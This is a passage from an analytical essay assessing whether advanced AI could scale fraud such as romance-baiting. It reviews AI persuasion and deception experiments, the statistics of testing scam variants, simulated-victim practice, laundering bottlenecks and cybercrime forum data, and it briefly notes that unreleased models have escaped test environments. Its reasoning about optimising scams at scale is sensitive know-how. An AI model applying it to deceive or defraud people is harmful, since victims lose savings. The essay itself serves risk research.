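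*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't see the evidence that would best show which row of the table is closest to the truth. We have good reason to expect AI well beyond today's level, which is enough for a moderate version of premise 2. The strong claim requires improvement to continue much further, and the lack of an obvious bottleneck over one year is weak evidence that it will.

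### From code to conversation

Much of the recent progress has come in subjects where a computer can check the answers. The research group Epoch AI analysed whether AI capabilities have accelerated and found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. AI companies train models on these subjects by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a computer can score it quickly and the score is hard to dispute. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a score.

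Results from METR's new tasks partly support that caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Todd replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly. He cites another test, in which models score arguments about philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent by November. He estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and argues that skills learned on easy-to-check tasks carry over to them. If he is right, the lack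 of a quick score delays improvement but doesn't prevent it.

Some parts of fraud are easy to check. A computer can confirm that a fake shop's website loads or that the figures in a forged invoice add up, so progress in programming would help with these parts almost directly. It is much harder to score a scammer's reply to a victim who, after three weeks of chatting, asks why his new friend never wants to meet.

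Models have nonetheless picked up a good deal of social skill without practising fraud. In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, a general-purpose model did at least about as well as lightly trained people at winning a stranger's trust, though its training had not rewarded successful scams. It had learned from human writing, which is full of flattery, excuses and lies. The lack of quick feedback is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI can match an ordinary swindler, but a better reason to doubt that it would soon far surpass the best ones, because human writing contains few examples of anyone more persuasive than they are.

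### Learning from slow and noisy results

To go beyond its human examples, an AI would have to find out which of its own ideas work. A programming system that needs ten seconds to test each change can run nearly half a million tests in a row in eight weeks. A romance-baiting scam gives only one result per victim in that time. That result is also noisy, because a good approach may fail if the victim has no savings or a daughter notices the messages, and a clumsy one may succeed if the victim is unusually lonely that month.

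Noise makes small improvements hard to see. Suppose a fraud succeeds in 1.0 per cent of attempts, and a new version succeeds in 1.1 per cent. That is a gain of a tenth, which would be well worth having. A standard test accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and has an 80 per cent chance (its power) of detecting a real one. The number of attempts needed for each version, n, is roughly

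n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 163,000

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.001 is the difference between the two success rates. Because that difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. Big improvements are much easier to detect, and a version that doubled the success rate to 2 per cent would need only about 2,300 attempts on each side.

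Testing both versions takes about 326,000 attempts, which favours very large operators. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues studied, roughly 260 people handled the early conversations. If each started ten new ones a week, the comparison would take them almost two and a half years, and by then banks and victims would have changed. An AI that started a million conversations a week would start enough in just over two days, and then only have to wait for them to finish. All its copies could use what it learned at once, whereas rival gangs have little reason to share what they learn.

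The test would also pay for itself, since it would produce about 3,400 successful frauds. But unlike a programmer's failed tests, which harm nobody and leave no witnesses, it would have victims who could report it. If 14 per cent of them did, the rate in the 2017 survey the Consumer Federation used, the authorities would receive about 480 complaints.

The figure of 163,000 overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a fraudster can adopt whichever version is ahead without meeting a scientific standard of proof. After 10,000 attempts with each, the better version would be ahead about three times in four. He would make more mistakes this way, but he would still improve on average. He could also watch for earlier signs, such as whether people keep replying. If 30 per cent of people reply to one version and 33 per cent to another, about 3,800 attempts with each are enough to tell them apart.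 But he may end up with a version that gets more replies but no more money, and clicks in the phishing trials are limited evidence for the same reason.

Even at unlimited scale, an AGI would have to wait to learn whether a scam had worked. If a scam takes six weeks from first message to payment, a year allows eight complete rounds of testing. If each round raised the success rate by a tenth, a rate of 1.0 per cent would grow to about 2.1 per cent, since 1.1⁸ is 2.14. A large operator could gain more in each round by testing many changes at once, and scams that finish in a day would allow far more rounds. But when one improvement builds on another, the AGI has to wait for the first result, and running faster would not make a cautious person decide sooner.

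### Practising on simulated people

An AI might avoid the wait by practising on simulated victims. With one model playing the swindler and another the target, a six-week courtship could be simulated in minutes. Systems that play chess or Go became better than any human partly by playing against themselves. In those games, however, the rules determine who wins. In a simulated fraud, whether the victim pays depends on the model playing the victim, so the practice is useful only to the extent that the model behaves like real people.

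Language models can be good at predicting what people will say. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, out of a maximum of 1. Newer models may well do better. Many of those experiments tested how a message changes people's opinions or intentions, so it is hard to dismiss practice on simulated people altogether.

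Survey results are weak evidence about fraud, because the participants answered questions after a brief encounter with a text and had nothing to lose by changing their opinions. A high correlation across very different experiments also doesn't mean that a model can choose between two similar approaches. Suppose the real effects in such a collection typically lie five percentage points from their average. With a correlation of 0.85, the predictions would typically be off by about 2.6 points, which is 26 times the gap between success rates of 1.0 and 1.1 per cent. Predictions for two similar versions would share some of that error, so comparing them would be more accurate than this, but perhaps not accurate enough to pick the better one.

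An AI that practises for a long time against a simulation can also learn to exploit the simulation's faults. If the simulated pensioner happens to give in whenever someone apologises three times, the AI will learn to apologise three times. The more it trains, the more such quirks it will find, so it will seem to improve steadily while getting no better with real pensioners.

A rough simulation could still help to rule out bad approaches. If it narrowed a thousand approaches to the ten most promising, the AI would need to test only those ten on real people, and could use the results to correct the simulation. Records of honest selling and fund-raising might help too, since they show when people hand over money, though seldom how they behave once they suspect a lie. With both, an AI could learn to defraud people much faster than a criminal gang can by trial and error, but it would still have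 to check what it had learned on real victims, and some of them would complain.

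## How persuasive a machine can become

Premise 3 is that persuasive power keeps rising with capability. The weak claim needs only a competent persuader, but the strong claim needs one far better than any living swindler. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on well over 100,000 people, but nearly always on politics, quizzes or charities, because no ethics committee would approve a study that took participants' savings.

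### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI that argues for it, and then rate it again. A control group typically chats about something neutral. If average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the persuasive AI and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the AI's effect is 10 percentage points.

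An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move at all. A political campaign might welcome either result, but a swindler would much prefer the second, because he needs to change a few people's minds by a large amount.

Other experiments measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus. Behaviour is closer to what a fraudster wants, but the sums are tiny.

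### Larger models

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led four of the main studies. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training run made the model 1.59 points more persuasive (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13).

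If that trend held for three more tenfold increases in computing power, a thousandfold increase in total, the gain would be 3 × 1.59, or about 4.8 points. A model that shifts opinions by 12 points today would then shift them by about 17. That difference would matter in a political campaign, but the model would still be far from irresistible.

The forecast could be too high or too low. The steady slope comes mainly from open models that all received the same additional training from the researchers after the main run. Among models that AI companies had finished training themselves, the slope was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Over three tenfold increases, that interval ranges from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 5.6.

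But scale is only one way to improve a model. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points because of later training, which is more than the 3.2 points the line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Training aimed at persuasion raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A self-improving AI would presumably look for better training methods as well as more chips, and the line can't predict how much those methods would help.

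Gains from training may run out too. The same persuasion training added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested short political texts by a small model on 835 people. Training the model on persuasive writing raised its effect by a modest 0.3 standard deviations, and a further stage based on comparisons between stronger and weaker arguments added no measurable gain.

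An earlier study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), had suggested that a ceiling was close. In it, 25,982 Americans each read one message of about 200 words, in most cases written by one of 24 models. The persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count, so a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gained about 2.9 points. The leading models of the time did barely better than one with 7 billion parameters.

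A logarithmic curve has diminishing returns but no ceiling. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters adds as much persuasiveness as going from 1 to 10 billion, though at far greater cost. The argument for a ceiling came from a second finding, that larger models were more persuasive only because they more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best models already did all this perfectly, so they had no room left to improve.

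However, the ceiling applied only to single messages. About a year later, in the 2025 study, conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message from the same model.

Tests of newer models have not settled whether greater general ability makes a model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On one immigration policy, a chat with an AI raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of a minute or less. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no clear difference between AI and campaign adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to gains in general capability.

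Their ranking of the models fits that explanation poorly. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was usually the least persuasive, although it had recently scored about twice as high as a leading OpenAI model on a test of expert knowledge. The comparison with videos also fails to separate two effects, since viewers could neither argue with the video nor get answers from it.

### AI against expert persuaders

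A comparison of human and AI persuaders is fairer when both use the same text chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. These people were not told whether their partner was human. The AI models were leading ones from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions.

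The human side was strong. It included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive people in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
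|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but the AI in the same experiment still shifted them by 4.1 points more.

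These averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. To check, the researchers made 318 separate estimates for the people in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. They did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or professional con artists, and everyone had to type to strangers. The canvassers, who had each had around 10,000 conversations in their careers, may have been more persuasive in person.

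### Speed, length and the reader's time

The elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one part of the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

The AI may be more persuasive because it makes more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. More claims may give people more chances to hear the one argument that convinces them, or a long list may look impressive in itself. If the number of claims explains the AI's lead, that lead is poor evidence that an even more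 intelligent machine would be more persuasive.

The correlation can't prove that claims make models more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that instructing models to rely on information made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

On the other reading, the restricted AI is impressive in itself. It shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, as much as coached debaters and about twice as much as ordinary people. A syndicate would gain even from a machine that only matched world champions, because the workers in a scam compound are less persuasive than that.

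A fraudster needs to slow his AI down only when it poses as a person. A new romantic partner who answered every message with 300 words in under a second would soon arouse suspicion, so the restricted AI is probably the better guide to how persuasive a machine could be in romance-baiting. A fake investment service with an openly automated adviser could use the AI's full speed.

If an AI persuades mainly by making more claims, the reader's time limits how many it can usefully make. The AI sent about six and a half replies per conversation, or roughly 1,900 words. Reading them takes eight minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 went with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, tripling them again might add another 4, but at the same density the reader would need 24 minutes to read 5,700 words.

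A cleverer AI could get round this by choosing better claims instead of making more. It might also learn enough about each person to pick the argument that suits them. But in the 2025 study, giving models personal information such as age, politics and the reasons for someone's opinion added less than half a point on average. Weeks of private conversation would reveal much more, and would give the person plenty of time to read the AI's arguments.

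Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that human psychology sets hard limits on persuasion, but no experiment has located one. If there is a limit, the results so far put it above the best human debaters in text. They give little reason to expect an AGI to surpass today's models by as much in persuasion as it might in mathematics.

### From opinions to money

A fraudster has to persuade victims to hand over money, and getting people to act is partly a separate problem from getting them to agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

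The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, though so few data points could miss a moderate correlation. Still, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for winning signatures. The measured gains from larger models were in changing opinions, so they may be a poor guide to how much more money a larger model could extract.

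The eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, a fairly narrow range. The researchers suspect that the hard part of changing behaviour is getting people into a conversation at all, and their participants were paid to have one.

For the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then could give the charity any part of a real £1 bonus. On average, those who chatted with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, while those who chatted with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase.

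More people gave after talking to the AI, but the larger difference was in how much each donor gave. The researchers didn't slow the AI down in this experiment, so nobody knows whether speed explains its lead here too. When they offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

People can also find an AI convincing without doing anything differently. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won. Those who first talked to an AI rated it as much more convincing and trustworthy than those with human advisers rated theirs. Yet they pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice,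 differences small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody had told that AI to raise more money, and it mostly affirmed what people already planned to do, so the result doesn't show that persuasion fails when larger sums are at stake. It is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people how persuasive they found a machine.

The experiment closest to investment fraud comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one after either chatting with an AI that favoured one fund or reading equally one-sided information cards. The AI reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, and it led more of them to stake a real bonus, about a pound in Britain or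 a dollar in America, on their chosen strategy.

Telling the model explicitly to use manipulative tactics did not significantly increase the number of people who staked their bonus. In a similar test with health supplements, the AI had no significant effect on spending. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Because results varied so much between topics and countries, a figure from British politics is a weak basis for predicting how American pensioners would respond to a fake fund.

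### Lies and repeated contact

Fraud depends on false claims, and in these short conversations, making false claims hardly reduced a persuader's effectiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no link between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up. In the 2025 study, a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that was not, but it was not clearly less persuasive either.

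*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate deception in a quiz. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35 per cent if it was a person. People working alone got about 30 per cent of answers wrong. Deception by the AI raised that error rate by about 15 percentage points, and deception by humans raised it by about 8.

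Claude's lead began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each of the nine that followed. After firmly rejecting one of its false arguments, people went along with Claude 61 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent otherwise. For human persuaders, the rate barely fell in the same situation. An AI that had to keep up a lie for weeks would have many chances to slip.

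People's loss of trust in an AI that misleads them depends on whether they can find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI, which in some cases had argued for the wrong answer every time. This consistently wrong AI persuaded participants 21 per cent of the time if they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48 per cent of the time if they did not. The higher rate was no lower than for an AI that had always been right.

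In a fake investment, the fraudster supplies the feedback. The victim sees a growing balance on a screen and may get no honest information until she tries to withdraw her money. She is more like the participants who got no feedback, so the decline that Liu and colleagues measured is less reassuring. A quiz taker may know that an answer is wrong, but few people can tell from a chat whether a trading platform exists.

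### From £1 to a life's savings

The experiments measured average effects on people who had agreed to take part, but a fraudster can drop everyone who hesitates and concentrate on the few who don't. A small average effect can also greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. If willingness to send money to a stranger follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above average will do it, then 135 people in every 100,000 will.

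Suppose an AI makes everyone more willing to pay by 0.15 standard deviations, about as much as the AI raised support for the causes in the second petition experiment. The number who pay rises to 219, an increase of more than 60 per cent. Real people don't all shift by the same amount, and no one has measured this curve for fraud. But in the petition study, the AI's effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Someone who already hopes to find love or easy profits may likewise need little persuasion.

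Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The decline protects voters better than it protects fraud victims, because a fraudster stays in touch and needs the belief to last only until the money arrives. The seven-day trust experiment suggests that an AI can maintain such contact at least as well as a lightly trained person, though the experiment involved no money.

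Time can also help the victim, who over several weeks can look up the company's name or mention the investment to her daughter. Liu and colleagues banned web searches during the quiz, and Akbulut and colleagues did not let people in their political task leave the browser window. An AI's success in a 14-minute argument is not evidence that it could also out-argue the people the victim might consult.

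The experiments differ from real fraud most in the size of the payment. A participant who gives up 21 pence of a bonus she received minutes earlier loses nothing she had counted on, while the average loss in the FBI complaints that mention AI is about $40,000. People may think much harder before sending that much, but they may also send it in several smaller payments, each of which seems reasonable after the last.

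## The stages of fraud that better conversation does not speed up

After a victim agrees to pay, the fraudster still has to receive the money and keep it. Premise 4 is that no such stage limits the total amount stolen. If the premise is true, a machine that can talk to a million people at once can also collect from everyone it persuades. Otherwise, much of the extra persuasion brings in no money.

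A rental scam goes through the usual stages of fraud. The swindler prepares photographs and an advert, attracts people who need a flat, persuades some of them to pay a deposit, receives the payments in an account, and turns them into money he can spend before anyone freezes it. Romance-baiting follows the same order, but uses a fake trading platform instead of a flat and weeks of messages instead of a few emails. Large operations also need managers, technicians and some protection from the police.

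Suppose the swindler's adverts attract 60 people in a week who would each make a deposit if persuaded. He has time to persuade 20 of them, but his accounts can receive only 12 payments before the banks close them, so he takes 12 deposits. A chatbot that lets him persuade all 60 would not increase that number, because his accounts could still receive only 12 payments. If he had accounts for 40 payments and kept writing his own messages, he would take 20 deposits. Conversation would then be the slowest stage, and adding the chatbot would raise the total to 40.

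### A compound without conversation workers

Gressel and colleagues collected staffing data on a scam division in Myanmar, which allow a rough calculation for a real operation. About 87 per cent of its roughly 300 staff found victims and won their trust. The other 13 per cent, about 39 people, took over once a victim was ready to invest, managed the division, ran its technical systems and laundered the money. The calculation assumes that an AI does all the work of the 87 per cent at no cost.

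If the 39 were already fully occupied, they could not handle more victims, so the division would save the cost of 261 workers but take the same amount of money as before.

If all 261 could switch to the remaining work, 300 people would do what 39 had done, and output could rise to about 7.7 times the old level (300 ÷ 39). Better conversation alone could not raise the same 300 people's output any further.

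A formula covers the cases in between. Let s be how many times faster the conversation work becomes and r how many times faster the rest becomes, and assume that staff can move wherever they are needed. Then

output compared with before = 1 ÷ (0.87 ÷ s + 0.13 ÷ r)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

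| Conversation work | Rest unchanged | Rest twice as fast | Rest ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Ten times as fast | 4.6 times | 6.6 times | 10 times |
| 100 times as fast | 7.2 times | 13.6 times | 46 times |
| Needs no labour | 7.7 times | 15.4 times | 77 times |

At first, faster conversation increases output the most. Once conversation is 100 times as fast, making it instant adds very little, while doubling the speed of the other stages nearly doubles output. Only automating every stage removes the labour limit.

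The true limit could be higher or lower than 7.7, because a head count is a crude measure of work. Some of the 39 presumably spend their time supervising the conversation workers, which would be unnecessary once those workers had gone. If 13 of them do nothing else, the work of only 26 people remains, and the limit rises to 11.5. A good enough AI might also take over the persuading that senior staff do at the final stage. But the count leaves out the compound's managers, who provide food and lodging and secure protection from local authorities. If those services could not grow, output would stop rising well before it reached 7.7 times the old level.

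The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that workers can move freely between jobs. A syndicate is unlikely to put trafficked workers it holds by force in charge of its money. It could hire specialists instead. Doubling the division's output would have taken another 300 people before automation and would take another 39 afterwards, if the syndicate could find and trust them.

The staffing data doesn't show how busy the 39 were. But Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, or nearly $19 billion a year. The syndicates have been able to work at a very large scale without reaching the limit on laundering, whatever it is.

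### Where criminal businesses get stuck

Researchers who study cybercrime as a business have long looked for its slow stages. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask six questions about any new crime: what must exist before it can start, what keeps newcomers out, how it can grow, what inhibits that growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and what finally limits it. The last three questions correspond closely to premises 4, 6 and 5, respectively.

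The framework helps to distinguish making fraud easier to enter from making existing operations easier to expand. A chatbot that writes fluent Spanish removes one barrier for newcomers who want to defraud Spanish speakers, but it does not necessarily remove whatever limits an established gang's growth. AI could therefore produce many more small fraudsters without producing a very large operation.

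Lack of finance is one obstacle to a criminal gang's growth. A gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits, according to a summary of the framework on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge.

That delays a very profitable fraud but does not prevent it. A gang that started with $10,000 and doubled its capital every six weeks would have $2.56 million after 48 weeks. An AI that had to pay for the computers it ran on would also have to build up capital this way, and its capital would keep doubling only as long as the other stages kept up.

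Another obstacle is dependence on other criminals. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes how online crime changed from a business run by one group into a market where a single scam may involve a dozen parties. In its main example, someone who advertises counterfeit handbags on Twitter relies on separate suppliers for fake accounts, web hosting, card payments and the bags themselves. Specialists make each step cheaper, but the whole scheme can fail if one of them disappears. The paper therefore recommends that defenders attack these links instead of only protecting each possible victim.

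Payment has often looked like the easiest stage of fraud to disrupt. In the 2011 study "Click Trajectories", Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed a very large number of links in spam emails and made test purchases. They found that card payment was the step where spammers had the fewest alternatives and where switching would cost them the most. Spammers could register and host websites in many places, but a handful of banks handled the payments for about 95 per cent of the medicines, copied goods and software on offer.

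The spammers in that study sold goods by credit card before cryptocurrency was widely used, so today's investment scams may not depend on so few institutions. But later research on anonymous online marketplaces, led by Rolf van Wegberg, suggests that collecting the money was still a problem. Cash-out services were the type of cybercrime product sold most often there between 2011 and 2017. Many criminals evidently could not turn stolen money into spendable money by themselves, but enough others were willing to do it for a fee.

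Those others are often not technical people. Lusthaus (2025) lists coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and their protectors among the people in the cybercrime industry. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls cashing out "decidedly less technical" than work such as writing malicious software. Less technical work is not necessarily easier to automate, since a language model can write a program in seconds but can't walk into a bank.

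### AI on a fraud forum

If AI were speeding up every stage of fraud, criminals would presumably talk about it at every stage. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for such talk on Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, and assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud. Then they searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of chatbots and image generators.

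| Stage | Subject of discussion | Posts and comments | Number that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and infrastructure | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
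| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Across all six stages, 0.30 per cent of posts and comments mention AI. The cash-out community had five mentions, but would have had about 33 at that rate and about 117 at the hacking community's rate. The difference is far too large to be chance. AI also came up late in discussions of the final stages, first appearing in the banking community 18 months after the release of ChatGPT and in the cash-out community after 27 months.

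Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI "saturates" the communities that build knowledge and leaves the operational stages largely untouched. The figures support the second claim better than the first, since only about 1 per cent of what people wrote in the hacking community mentioned AI. The share of AI mentions also separates hacking from everything else more clearly than it separates knowledge from operations. Forged documents, which count as an operational stage, had a slightly higher share than methods of fraud, which count as knowledge.

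None of the nine communities is devoted to long conversations with victims, and much of the discussion concerns stolen cards, forged papers and ways to deceive banks and shops. The study therefore can't show directly that AI has sped up conversation more than cash-out. It does show that people who discussed cash-out on this forum said little about AI, while those who discussed hacking tools mentioned it regularly.

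Fraudsters on the forum also seem to specialise. Of 50,761 accounts, 71.6 per cent discussed only one stage. In total, 259 were active in both the banking and the cash-out communities, compared with about 892 expected by chance, given how widely each user posted. Only 89 accounts covered the last three stages and at least one earlier stage. Some people may use different accounts for different purposes, so the real separation could be smaller.

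Specialisation can support either side of the argument, depending on why criminals specialise. If the reason is that each skill takes years to learn, an AI that already has all the skills could run the whole chain without finding and paying strangers. But skill alone would not be enough if criminals specialise because each stage needs its own contacts, documents or accounts.

The typical post in the cash-out community drew four comments, compared with three in the early stages and two in the communities on forged documents and banks. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each laundering problem may be different, that people in a small community may reply more readily, or that mistakes there are so serious that people ask for more advice. If cash-out does involve a lot of puzzling over individual cases, AI could be a useful adviser. The researchers expect AI to appear first in cash-out if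 it ever finds substantial operational use on the forum. They could not tell whether its absence so far reflects a real limit, a delay, or the way people talk in semi-public places.

### A gang in a box

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) covers a much wider range of forums. It first appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised. It draws on CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers selected 97,895 threads that started between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. They later extended the sample to July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads.

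Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of the original threads closely. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. A language model failed at the finer sorting. It was roughly 80 per cent accurate at picking out threads about AI and coding, but almost always put them in the wrong category.

The paper describes two possible futures for AI in cybercrime. In the more dramatic one, which Hughes and colleagues call the Stand-Alone Complex after a Japanese science fiction series, criminals can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a set of AI agents that does most of a gang's work. They still expect some human labour to remain, because improvised tools break down and rival gangs, police and technology companies keep changing their tactics. In the milder future, called Vibercrime after "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting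 an AI write it), criminals use AI to save time on coding and administration, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

So far, the forums look more like the milder scenario. By mid-2026, the researchers had found no evidence that AI had caused major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime. Skilled people used it to save time, much as they do in legitimate firms, while beginners often did better with ready-made programs than with AI. AI had a larger effect where criminals already relied on automation, including social media bots, spam websites built to rank highly in searches, and some romance scams.

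The findings on logistics bear most directly on premise 4. Hughes and colleagues describe automating "boring" work, such as administration, customer management and cashing out, as a key barrier to growth for many cybercrime businesses. Yet they found almost no discussion of AI agents for such work, and no market for AI cash-out services. They argue that if such tools worked well, someone would already be selling them or writing guides to them, as happened with earlier tools.

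After January 2026, forum members began to use Claude for coding on a large scale. It then became common for members to start threads announcing that they had finished a piece of software with AI's help, but complaining that they could not make money from it. Not all of these projects were criminal, but they show the same pattern as the rental swindler with too few accounts. AI had sped up the programming, and the difficulty was now getting paid.

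*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* seems to attribute a somewhat larger effect on fraud to AI in its revised version than in its accepted version. The accepted version's abstract ends by suggesting that even complaints about the rise of the "Vibercriminal" may exaggerate the disruption so far. The revised abstract drops that sentence. It finds disruptive uses of AI mainly in automating routine work, such as running large numbers of bots, writing to potential victims and deceiving them, and describes growth in existing kinds of cybercrime rather than a break with them. This fits the evidence that AI has helped most with contacting and talking to people.

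Hughes and colleagues call AGI "entirely hypothetical" and say that stories in which an AI escapes and seizes control of vital systems seem to be science fiction, although they acknowledge that a few unreleased models have escaped their test environments. They also argue that such stories make the technology look more powerful than it is, which attracts investors and encourages rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

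Showing who benefits from a prediction does not show that it is false. The data can't settle the matter either, because they cover small-time criminals' use of chatbots up to mid-2026, which is little evidence about a far more capable system. A more useful objection in the same paper is that criminals may not adopt a method that succeeds in a laboratory, because an older and simpler one may cost less. The syndicates that kept trafficked workers did so because the workers were cheaper than AI. But that advantage lasts only until prices change, and the researchers themselves expect new criminal markets to emerge if legitimate companies learn to automate whole businesses with AI agents.

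### What open forums miss

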